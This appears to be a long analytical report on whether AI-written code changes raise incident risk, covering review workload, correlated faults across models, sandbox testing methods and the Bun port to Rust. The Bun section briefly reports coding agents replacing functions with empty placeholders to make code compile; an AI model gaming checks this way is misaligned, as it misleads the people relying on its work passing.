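Google's study suggests that AI changes are no riskier than human ones after passing the checks, while DORA and Faros suggest that greater AI use is associated with more failures per change. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, writes that measurements by organisations with competing interests all show output rising and quality falling. Google's revert rate is an exception. Much of the disagreement arises because the sources compare different things.

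Tran and colleagues compared AI changes with human changes at the same company. DORA compared people who use more AI with people who use less, and Faros followed teams as their use increased. The DORA and Faros results therefore also reflect everything else that happens when a team adopts AI, including any loss of care with the changes people still write themselves.

Suppose 1% of changes cause an incident in January, whoever writes them. By December, AI has added so many changes that reviewers have less time for each one, and the rate has risen to 1.15% for AI and human changes alike. A study like Google's would find no difference between the AI and human incident rates in either month. Telemetry like Faros's would show a 15% increase in incidents per change. Both results would be correct, and AI would still have caused the increase by adding to the reviewers' workload.

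Differences between the companies probably matter too. The changes in Google's study went through a central review system, whereas Faros found that merges without review had increased by 76.3%. The studies also measure different outcomes, and a team can have an incident without reverting anything. Google's result gives approvers a reason not to penalise a change merely because AI wrote it, while the other results give them a reason to check whether the company's review and testing have kept up with the number of changes.

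### Review time does not grow with volume

AI can multiply the number of changes much faster than a company can hire and train people who understand its systems. Suppose a team has five reviewers who can each spare five hours a week. They have 15 minutes for each change if there are 100 a week, but only five minutes if there are 300. If the typical change also grows from 33 lines to 89, as in the comparison at Google, the time per line falls from 27 seconds to about three.

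In three seconds, a reviewer can read a short line but can't work out what it will do to the rest of the system. They will look for a quicker reason to approve, and the sandbox pass is already on the screen. Their approval then looks like a separate check, although it only repeats the sandbox result.

Incidents can grow faster than the number of changes if the team's time for careful reading stays fixed. Suppose 0.4% of the changes that pass the sandbox would cause an incident, and careful reading catches half of those. A team that reads all 100 of its weekly changes should expect 0.2 incidents a week, or one every five weeks. If the number rises to 300 and the team still has time to read only 100, it approves the other 200 on the sandbox pass alone. It should then expect 0.2 + 0.8 incidents, or one a week. The number of incidents is five times as high with three times as many changes, even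 though neither the changes nor the sandbox has become worse. The team could do better by reading the riskiest 100, if it can tell which those are.

Some evidence suggests that teams are reading less of the code they approve. Besides the rise in unreviewed merges, Faros cites New Relic's finding that 62% of teams often ship AI code without checking it line by line. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which teams described pressure on reviews. These findings again come from vendors, but they agree with Soualhi and Suleiman's finding that many of the agents' mixed changes entered projects unreviewed.

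Review does not have to disappear when the number of changes rises. At Google, reviewers commented 1.39 times as often on AI changes as on human ones. But the median AI change had 2.7 times as many lines, so reviewers may have made only about half as many comments per line, either because they found less to object to or because they read each line less closely. Tran and colleagues tested whether tired or overly trusting reviewers let inefficient AI code through, and found no clear link between the length of a review and whether such code survived. More review time may therefore do little to catch subtle inefficiency, though the test did not cover faults that cause outages.

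Rules that require a person's approval, such as Amazon's mandatory peer review for production access, also take up reviewers' limited time. If a company adds a required approval without freeing any time for it, reviewers may sign off more often but read less of what they approve.

A rise in the number of changes also strains testing capacity. Anthropic now describes its bottleneck as infrastructure built for human-scale development, including the systems that run automated tests. Twelve times as many changes require twelve times as many test runs if each change is to be tested as fully as before. A company that cannot run that many may run only some of the tests on each change, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the change works.

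### The patch-related outages of November 2026

Security fixes put the most pressure on approvers, because their number grows quickly and delaying them is dangerous. *AI buries engineering teams in security fixes* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes software maintainers, including those at Google, receiving AI-generated reports of real vulnerabilities faster than engineers can fix the flaws. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to a CNBC report cited in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

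In mid-November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency all had outages in the same week. Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack, and a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner later told Forlini that all the outages were linked to the botched installation of security patches.

The attribution is plausible but second-hand. Warner's spokesperson did not run any of the systems that failed. The *Washington Sun* reported that the banks' chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI-driven patches were to blame. Their own statements would be much better evidence, because they can consult their engineers and logs, but the public has only the newspaper's account. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that "a deluge of patches" had caused some of the recent outages, without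 saying which. Forlini herself noted that neither politicians nor businesses had clearly explained what happened. The Microsoft 365 outage only days earlier had a different cause.

According to these statements, AI found the flaws. They don't show that it wrote the patches, or that any patch passed sandbox testing before it failed. If the attribution is right, the outages are evidence about haste and volume rather than about AI-written code. Cliff Steinhauer of the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini: "We don't always have time to fully test every update".

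Steinhauer nevertheless denied that the outages show a failure of implementation. Attackers can exploit known flaws while a company is still testing the fix. He compared patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems.

His argument is strong when a breach does far more damage than an outage. Suppose a bank has 1,000 patches to install. Each has a 0.4% chance of causing an outage if installed immediately, or 0.2% after another week of testing. During that week, attackers have a 0.1% chance of exploiting each unpatched flaw, and a breach does ten times as much damage as an outage. Installing all the patches immediately would lead to four outages on average. Waiting would lead to an average of two outages and one breach, which together do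 as much damage as 12 outages.

The bank can also treat some patches differently from others. If 100 of the flaws account for nearly all the risk of attack, perhaps because anyone on the internet can reach them, it can patch those immediately and test the patches for the other 900 for a week. It should then expect 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2 outages and very few breaches. This only works if the engineers, who are already overworked, can find time to identify the 100 dangerous flaws quickly.

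## The same fault in many systems at once

A company can use the average risk per change to calculate how many incidents to expect, but not whether they will happen one at a time. If 100 companies each install a change with a 1% chance of taking down their main system, and the failures are independent, one system will fail on average. There is a 37% chance that no system fails, a 0.3% chance that five or more do, and less than one chance in ten million that ten or more do.

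If all 100 systems instead share one fault and one trigger, they fail together or not at all. The average is still one failure (1% × 100), but there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 100 do.

Losing 100 systems at once does more damage than losing them on 100 different days. When one bank's payments stop, customers can use another bank and suppliers can send engineers to help, but neither works when every bank is down. Yet each company's approver sees the same 1% risk in both cases, and could not find the difference in the company's own incident records.

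### The beta factor

Reliability engineers describe cases between these extremes with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a system's failures that have a cause in common with the other systems. If q is the total chance that a system fails:

chance of a shared failure = β × q

chance of an independent failure = (1 − β) × q

If q is 1% and β is 10%, each system has a 0.1% chance of failing along with all the others and a 0.9% chance of failing independently.

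| 100 systems, each with a 1% risk | β = 0 | β = 10% | β = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fails | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Chance that all fail | practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |

If the companies install a change like this every week, a 0.1% chance of losing all 100 systems each time becomes about a 5% chance of losing them all at least once in a year. A shared cause also makes backups much less useful. If two systems each have a 1% risk and fail independently, both would fail once in 10,000 changes. With β at 10%, both would fail about 11 times as often.

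The 10% is only an illustration, because β is hard to measure for software. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) had too little operating data for nuclear plant controls, so they estimated β by having analysts score a system's defences. The hardware version of their method gives a β of at most 30%. For software they raised the limit to 99.9%, because identical copies of a program contain identical defects.

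In their account, software systems fail together when they share both a defect and the event that triggers it. One of their examples is a developer who puts the same defect into several controllers. An AI model that writes code for many companies could do the same on a larger scale.

Copies of the same software don't always fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The pair survived 82% of software failures, because many occurred only when a machine was in a particular state, and the second machine was usually in a different one. If both copies failed in the remaining cases, β, the share of failures that affected both, was about 18%.

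### How AI-written changes could fail together

One model can write similar changes for many organisations. Suppose 100 online shops ask the same model for code to retry failed payments, and the model tends to leave out a random delay, so every shop's code tries again after exactly one second. After a brief interruption at the payment company, the shops all resend their failed payments at the same instant and overload the company's system. The change passed in each shop's sandbox because the simulated payment service received requests from only one shop. The 100 passes are little stronger evidence than one, since the shops ran nearly the same code through the same kind of test.

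One model can also write a change, its tests and its review. Suppose again that 200 of 10,000 changes are harmful. If tests miss half of these and reviews independently miss half, 50 get past both. But suppose 100 of the 200 contain an error that the model also makes when it writes tests and reviews code, such as assuming that every customer has only one address. If tests and reviews each miss 90% of those 100 and 10% of the others, 81 + 1 = 82 get past both. Each check still misses half of the harmful changes overall, so a company that measured the two miss rates separately would not notice the increase.

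Many systems can also change at the same time in response to one event, as when companies rush to install security patches. Outages can then cluster even if the changes don't share a fault. If 100 companies each make a change with a 1% risk of an outage, each on a different day, they should expect one outage over 100 days. If they all do it in one afternoon and the hurry raises each risk to 5%, they should expect five outages that afternoon. Rollback is also less attractive than usual because it brings back the security flaw.

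### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers have long hoped to avoid shared faults through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system runs them side by side and takes the majority answer. This would make failures extremely rare if the versions failed independently.

In their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million test cases.

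Six of the programs never failed, and 17 of the others were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case.

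Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch unique faults more easily, leaving the shared ones. If so, a sandbox can raise β even as it lowers the total risk. For example, if testing catches 90% of 80 unique faults but only half of 20 shared ones, eight unique faults and ten shared ones remain, and the shared proportion rises from 20% to 56%.

Eckhardt and Lee explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) why programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to be hard, and other programs may fail on it too.

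They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another it has a 60% chance. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails (0.4² + 0.6²) ÷ 2 = 26% of the time, not 25%. In general:

chance that both fail = (average chance of failure)² + variance of that chance

The variance measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. In the example of tests and reviews, the average chance of a miss was 50%, with one group of faults 40 percentage points above it and the other 40 below. The chance that both checks miss is therefore 0.5² + 0.4² = 41%, or 82 of the 200 harmful changes. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

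They also calculated what a majority vote would achieve for one set of assumed difficulties. Voting among five versions made failures about 100 times rarer, but it would have made them more than 100,000 times rarer if the versions failed independently. Voting can also backfire. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, adding more voters makes a wrong result on that input more likely.

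Supporters of N-version programming disputed the 1986 experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The results do partly favor the method, though. Littlewood and colleagues point out that groups of three of the students' programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

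Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests and went on to the million tests.

| | Students' programs | AI agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
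| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more should fail if independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Tests on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio doesn't show that agents make more varied mistakes, because one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for roughly three-quarters of the 115 joint failures that independence predicts. Without that program, the agents' ratio would be much higher.

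Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The task was to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far too big. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

Voting still helped. Average failures fell from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the 419 tests on which at least two programs in each language failed. So voting apparently removed almost all failures except those caused by the shared mistake.

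Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested more varied tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, the researchers counted the tests that both failed and compared this with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed. The overlap was significantly greater than chance for 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input allowed.

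A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, even when one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A company therefore gains little independence by giving the same model different instructions and using it as the reviewer.

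Research outside programming also suggests that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guesses among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who were both wrong would probably also match more than 33% of the time.

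The same researchers also had models judge other models' answers, which is closer to code review. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors limit voting. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

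*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, however, and forecasting is very different from writing software.

It is unclear whether better models will have more varied faults. Kim and colleagues, who measured the choice of wrong answers, found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Nogueira and colleagues, who measured failed software tests, found that stronger models had failure patterns less like those of other models. Both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models available, and the models Kim and colleagues studied are now old.

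### From experiments to production

The programming experiments measured shared faults by running every program on the same inputs, so an input that triggered a shared fault reached every program that had it. Companies have different customers, data and traffic, so a fault they all share may appear at different times, as in the Tandem records. Their existing code also differs, and a model that adapts to that code will write changes that are less alike than its solutions to a contest problem.

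Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence, because real projects add unclear requirements that models may misread in the same way. This argument is convincing when several models work from one company's request, but weaker when 100 companies each write their own. The percentages from these experiments therefore don't give a value of β for production, but they are good evidence against multiplying the miss rates of two AI checks as if the checks were independent.

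The argument that correlated faults in AI-written code could cause a wide outage rests on experiments and on shared faults of other kinds. Neither CrowdStrike's update nor the bank outages of November 2026 is a documented example of such an outage. CrowdStrike doesn't attribute its fault to AI, and the public statements about the banks don't show that their patches shared a fault.

### Changes that do harm only in combination

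Changes can also fail together without containing the same fault. Staging usually tests a change alone or with a few others, but 200 changes in one week form 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 ÷ 2). The 1986 experiment could not reveal faults of this kind because its programs were small and separate. Knight and Leveson noted that many faults in large systems occur in the connections between components.

Most pairs of changes are harmless because the two changes are unrelated. For example, new wording on an invoice will not interfere with a faster search page. Two changes can conflict when they share something, such as a data format, a setting or a limited resource, or when one removes something the other needs.

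For example, a shop has 40 servers that each open 20 connections to a database that allows 1,500 in total. One change raises the number of connections per server to 30, and another raises the number of servers to 60. Either change alone brings the total from 800 to 1,200, which is safe. Together they bring it to 1,800, and the database starts refusing connections.

If one pair of changes in 10,000 is harmful, 20 changes contain about 0.02 harmful pairs on average, while 200 changes contain about two. So if AI increases the number of changes tenfold, the number of pairs grows about 100-fold. At ten minutes each, testing all 19,900 pairs among 200 changes in one sandbox would take 138 days. But if each change shares a resource or a data format with only ten others, there are 1,000 pairs to test, which would take a week.

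Teams already test many combinations of changes without planning to, because each new change normally runs on top of everything merged before it. Sandboxes miss the most combinations when changes are made in parallel. If fifty agents all start from the same morning's copy of the code, none of their sandboxes contains the other 49 changes. Another test run on the combined code covers much of what the sandboxes miss, but it would not catch the database problem if the staging environment had only five servers.

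### Shared habits, shared repairs and staggered releases

Shared faults existed before AI programming because human developers use the same libraries, buy from the same vendors and learn the same habits. The students in the 1986 experiment made the same mistakes without talking to one another. The risk from AI should therefore be compared with the present level of shared faults, not with zero. The programming experiments don't show which is higher, but a model can introduce the same fault at thousands of companies in one week, while a programmer's habits usually affect only a few employers.

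Shared faults also have an advantage, because engineers can find them once and fix them everywhere. Suppose 100 companies have the same latent defect, and each has a 1% chance a week of meeting the conditions that trigger it. Without a warning, about 41 of them would have an outage within a year. If the first victim warns the others and they all install a fix within two weeks, only about two more should have an outage in the meantime. A warning doesn't help if the trigger is a date or an event that reaches every company at once.

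Finding every copy may also be difficult. A company can check whether it uses a faulty library by looking up the library's name and version number. When a model has written the same mistake into 100 programs, the code may differ in each, and nobody has a list of the affected programs. An AI agent could help search for the mistake once somebody has described it, but each company would still have to run the search and test its own repair.

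Using different models reduces shared faults but doesn't remove them. In the tests by Nogueira and colleagues, voting helped mixed groups more than single-model groups, but no combination of two models did better than the strongest model alone, which scored 0.98. Ron and colleagues found no failures in the programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the initial tests. So it makes sense to have the strongest available model write the change and a different one check it, instead of adding weaker models to a vote.

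The choice of a second check should depend on what the first is likely to miss. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model of deliberate diversity in which two development methods can fail together less often than they would by chance, if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. They doubted that anyone could justify assuming this in a real project. Still, an engineer who knows how many connections the production database allows, or a program that counts them, is more likely to catch a model's oversight than another model reading the same code.

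Companies can also install updates at different times. If the 100 companies install a vendor's update in groups of 20 over five days, a fault that appears within a day reaches 20 systems instead of 100, provided that the first group reports it and the others stop. But every company would rather wait than go first, and with a security patch, the last group stays exposed to attackers for four more days. Staggering also doesn't help with a fault triggered by a date after the fifth day, because all five groups will have installed the update by then.

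## Using AI to build more realistic environments and test more widely

A company that uses AI to write more changes can also use it to make its sandbox more like production, or to test more cases in the sandbox it already has. A more realistic sandbox lowers the miss rate by catching faults that appear only under conditions it previously lacked, such as a very large cluster. Testing more cases lowers the miss rate by catching faults that the existing sandbox could reveal, but only with inputs nobody had tried.

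The earlier example of 10,000 changes shows how more realistic environments and wider testing interact. Of the 200 harmful changes, 80 did damage only under a condition the sandbox lacked. Suppose the sandbox catches half of the other 120. Engineers could add the missing condition for 40 of the 80, test enough extra cases to catch 90% of the harmful changes the sandbox can reveal, or do both.

| Sandbox | Harmful changes missed | Miss rate | Risk after a pass |
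|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 140 of 200 | 70% | 1.4% |
| More realistic | 120 of 200 | 60% | 1.2% |
| More cases | 92 of 200 | 46% | 0.9% |
| Both | 56 of 200 | 28% | 0.6% |

Making the sandbox more realistic helps little here on its own, because a new condition is of limited use until the tests exercise it thoroughly. But even after engineers add conditions and test them thoroughly, 40 of the 56 remaining misses depend on a condition the sandbox still lacks.

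### Copies of outside services

Most programs depend on services that other companies run, and a sandbox often replaces these with a few scripted responses. A faithful imitation used to cost too much to build. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes how the company now makes working copies of Okta (a login service), Jira, Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. StrongDM's own software manages users' permissions across services like these.

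StrongDM needs good tests more than most companies do, because its rules forbid people to write or review the code. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking*, explains how the team makes a copy:

1. AI agents receive the service's public API documentation, which describes the requests other programs can send and the answers they should get.
2. The agents write a self-contained program that accepts those requests, and can add a simple user interface.
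3. The team uses popular client libraries, the ready-made code through which programmers normally reach the real service, as a compatibility target. If a library works with the real service but not with the copy, the copy is wrong.

StrongDM then compares the copy with the live service and corrects it until no more differences turn up.

The last two steps matter because a copy built only from documentation misses undocumented behavior. Suppose a payment company documents one confirmation per payment, but its service sends a second if the first gets no reply within ten seconds. The copy would always send one, so a shop's program that ships a parcel for every confirmation would pass against the copy but sometimes ship two parcels in production. The client library may contain code to handle duplicate confirmations because its developers have encountered them before. Comparing the copy with the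 live service would reveal the duplicates only if someone tested a slow reply.

As with any series of clean runs, the comparison is stronger evidence if StrongDM tries more requests and varies them more. It is weakest for failures. StrongDM values its copies partly because they can fail in ways that would be dangerous or impossible to cause in the live service, but it therefore cannot easily check that the original would fail in the same way.

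The copies also lack the originals' limits on how many requests a customer may send, which lets StrongDM run thousands of test scenarios an hour. A change that sends ten times too many requests would pass tests against the copies unless someone added the real limit. The originals also change over time, so someone has to compare the copies with them regularly.

StrongDM's description is good evidence that such copies are practical, but it doesn't show how far they lower the miss rate, because it gives no count of the harmful changes they caught or missed. The cost of the copies is also uncertain. StrongDM suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, but that covers all the team's AI use. Willison calculates this as $20,000 a month per engineer and finds it hard to justify. When he visited in October 2025, three people had working demonstrations of half a dozen copies after three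 months, using models that are now old.

### Traffic from production records

Even a perfect copy of production needs realistic requests. Engineers can record a sample of real requests, with their arrival times, and remove personal data. An AI agent can then measure how often each kind occurs, how large the requests are, and which tend to follow one another. It can use these measurements to write a program that produces new requests in the same proportions, at any volume. For the online shop, these would include overseas orders, baskets of 80 items and customers who press "Pay" twice, even if nobody had thought to script them.

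Before testing a change, engineers can run the current version under this traffic and compare the results with production. They know how that version behaves with real users, so a difference suggests that the sandbox or the traffic is unrealistic. Suppose an order search takes 400 milliseconds in production and 30 in the sandbox. An agent might find that production holds 40 million orders while the sandbox holds 10,000. Engineers would then load more invented orders and run the comparison again. An agent can repeat this for hundreds of measurements. It can also compare the two systems' machine types, software versions and settings, which is dull work that people tend to put off.

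A match between generated and real traffic holds only for the period in the records. Traffic from a quiet week in March contains no Christmas rush, and multiplying it by five assumes that Christmas shoppers behave like March shoppers. The records also come from the old version of the program. If a change moves the discount code to a different page, real customers will send their requests in a new order, but the generator will keep using the old one. Generated traffic is therefore most useful for testing changes that users should not notice, such as a faster database query.

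### Checking tests with planted faults

An agent can write hundreds of tests in minutes, but they help only if they fail when the code is wrong. Mutation testing checks this by putting a small fault in a copy of the program and running the tests on it. If a shop's program charges extra for parcels over 20 kg, the tool might change "over 20" to "20 or more". Tests with parcels of 5 kg and 30 kg miss this fault because they pass on both versions, even though they run every line of the shipping calculation. A test with a parcel of exactly 20 kg detects it.

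*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses AI both to plant faults and to write the tests. The tool starts from a plain-language description of a concern, in this case privacy faults that Meta's developers had found before. It plants a similar fault, assesses whether the fault changes the program's behaviour, and writes a test that passes on the original program and fails on the faulty version. It keeps the test only if no existing test catches the same fault.

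The tool went through 10,795 sections of code in seven Meta products. It planted 4,660 faults that it classified as real and produced 571 tests. Of these, 277 ran only lines that the existing tests already ran, so a team that kept only tests that run new lines would have discarded almost half. In trials with the Messenger and WhatsApp teams, engineers accepted 73% of the tests, although they considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

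These tests have to pass on the current code, so they guard against future mistakes but can also preserve an undetected bug as if it were intended. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the change under review instead. An AI model reads the change and its description, infers what the programmer was trying to do, and lists ways to get it wrong. The tool plants those mistakes in the old version, writes tests that detect them, and runs the tests on the new version. If a test passes on the old version and fails on the new one, the programmer may have made one of the predicted mistakes.

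Most warnings are false alarms because the programmer often meant to change the behaviour, as with a delivery formula that is supposed to produce new charges. The method gave at least one warning for 7.9% of the changes that Meta had already flagged as high-risk, compared with 1.6% for mutation-guided tests written without seeing the change. Becker and colleagues asked engineers about 41 warnings. Eight pointed to real faults, four of which would have caused serious failures in production.

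Preventing four serious failures in about six weeks is a good result, especially because engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. The study does not count the harmful changes that the tests missed.

Both of Meta's tools start from existing code. A test written from the requirement alone cannot copy a mistake in the code, but whoever writes it has to know exactly what the requirement means. In October 2026, Qi, Liu and colleagues had AI agents write such tests for 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*. The agents saw each requirement and the functions to call, but not the code that implemented it.

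The best setup wrote a test that passed on the correct code for 82.8% of the requirements. The test also detected every planted fault that the developers' own test detected for only 33.8% of the requirements. About 59% of the passing tests therefore missed at least one fault that the developers' test detected. This standard is strict, because an agent's test fails if it misses one of those faults, even if it catches others that the developers' test misses.

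More expensive models did not solve the problem. Replacing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with GPT-6 Sol in the same agent software made the tests 4.9 times as expensive to generate, and the share that met the standard fell from 33.8% to 31.3%. Of the tests that passed but did not meet the standard, at least 90% fell short where the requirement was ambiguous about the starting conditions or did not state the expected result. Most of these shortfalls happened because the agents lacked information that someone who knows the product could have given them.

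### Failures and timings on demand

A healthy sandbox rarely has full disks, lost messages or services that respond late. In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause such problems and check that the program recovers. Yuan and colleagues found that mishandled minor errors led to most catastrophic failures, so fault injection is a promising use of AI. An agent can list every call a program makes to another service and write a test for each way the call could fail. With 30 calls and five kinds of failure, that takes 150 tests. Testing every pair of failures takes about 11,000 tests, or a little over nine hours at three seconds each.

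Timing is harder to control, because the operating system normally decides which of several simultaneous tasks runs next. In deterministic simulation, a simulator chooses the order instead, based on a starting number called a seed. It also supplies the program's time, random numbers and messages. Engineers can reuse a seed to repeat a run exactly and study a rare failure, or change it to try another order. Because the clock is simulated, an hour's wait takes almost no time.

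Suppose two customers try to buy the last lamp in a shop. Each purchase has three steps: read the stock, take the payment and reduce the stock. The six steps can happen in 20 orders. In two of them, one purchase finishes before the other begins, and the shop sells one lamp. In the other 18, both customers see the lamp in stock and the shop sells it twice. An ordinary test might run only the two safe orders for months, while a simulation would probably find the fault within a few runs. With five customers and four steps each, there are about 300 billion orders, so the simulator can try only a sample.

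Adapting an existing program to run entirely inside a simulator takes slow, repetitive work, which AI agents could reduce. But a simulated disk fails only in the ways its programmer thought of. These simulators also usually run one event at a time, so they reveal little about what happens when many processor cores try to use the same data at once.

### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript. Its port to a new programming language is a rare public case in which an existing test suite was used to check a very large AI-written change. The original contained 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how Sumner had Claude translate the code into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner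 created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the port's success, but he published its faults in detail.

Up to 64 Claude agents worked at once. One translated a file, and at least two others looked for errors in the translation. One reviewer found code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice. When told to make the code compile, the agents replaced some functions with empty placeholders, so Sumner had to instruct the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

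Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use at list prices. Early in the work, 972 test files had failed, but by the merge the entire test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On Debian Linux, the suite consisted of 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 checks, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running. Besides tests of simple functions, it included tests for memory leaks, tests that used up all of a machine's network connections and tests that started about 10,000 processes.

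Two days after the merge, Liu (2026), a developer, objected that Claude had both written and reviewed the code and that no person had read all of it. Liu argued that a passing test suite confirms known behaviour on known paths, but not error handling, extreme conditions or simultaneous operations. That claim is too broad for a suite that includes stress tests, but some of the faults that later appeared were of the kind Liu described.

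By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and then broke. His team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently:

- One necessary instruction sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version for users. Live updating of web pages then broke for some projects, although it still worked in the developers' debugging version.
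- A temporary value that nobody had replaced cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that.
- One kind of text crashed the program if it had an odd number of bytes, whereas the old version had ignored the last byte.

A larger test project would have revealed the filename limit, and one more input would have revealed the crash.

The first numbered release in Rust, version 1.4, followed on 20 August. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) listed 202 fixes, 15 of them for regressions in version 1.4.0. For example, some web requests had timed out too early, and Bun on macOS could not find certain addresses behind a company VPN. The notes do not separate regressions caused by the port from those caused by other new code, and Bun's announcement of version 1.4 describes many new features. Version 1.4.1, an ordinary update,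 also introduced two regressions, which Bun fixed a day later in version 1.4.2.

The port therefore caused between 19 and 34 of these known regressions, or one for every 16,000 to 28,000 lines of the original code. That is a good result for 11 days' work, but it doesn't show what share of faults the tests missed, because nobody counted the separate faults they caught.

One customer, Prisma, tested the port under its own production conditions. Prisma hosts programs that run on Bun and pauses them when they are idle. In the old version, database connections that died during a pause could block new queries forever, but the port recovered. Prisma also compared the two versions on a script that read the same file repeatedly. The old version was using more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the port never went much above 118 MiB in 4,096. Bun's developers had released the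 old version with both faults despite its large test suite.

The Bun port is close to the best case for trusting a sandbox pass. It was meant to keep the program's behaviour the same, so the old version supplied the right answer for almost any input. The tests existed before the port and were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. The agents retried until the tests passed, which is risky, but it is hard to pass more than a million checks without reproducing most of the real behaviour. Bun also runs on single computers, so the test machines could closely resemble users' machines. Most changes are supposed to alter what the program does, so testers can't rely on the old version for the right answers in the same way.

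Even so, Sumner did not consider the pass enough for a release. Version 1.4 came out fourteen weeks after the merge. In the meantime, users could try preview versions, and Anthropic ran its own Claude Code on the port. His team also began fuzz testing the code that reads CSS, JavaScript and other file formats. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

### What proof adds

Unlike the tests, the Rust compiler could show that a property holds in every case, not only in the cases somebody tried. It does this through a limited form of machine-checked proof. In ordinary Rust code, the property is that the program never uses memory after releasing it. Because software checks the proof, it matters little whether a person or an AI wrote the code or the proof.

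Proof works best for small pieces of code whose requirements people can state exactly. A company might prove that a permission check never grants access without a matching rule, or that a program never reads past the end of a list. The second proof would have ruled out CrowdStrike's crash for every possible rule file. If the proof's assumptions are true, the miss rate falls to zero for violations of the proven property. It stays the same for all other faults, so a proof that the delivery charge is never negative does not show that the charge is correct.

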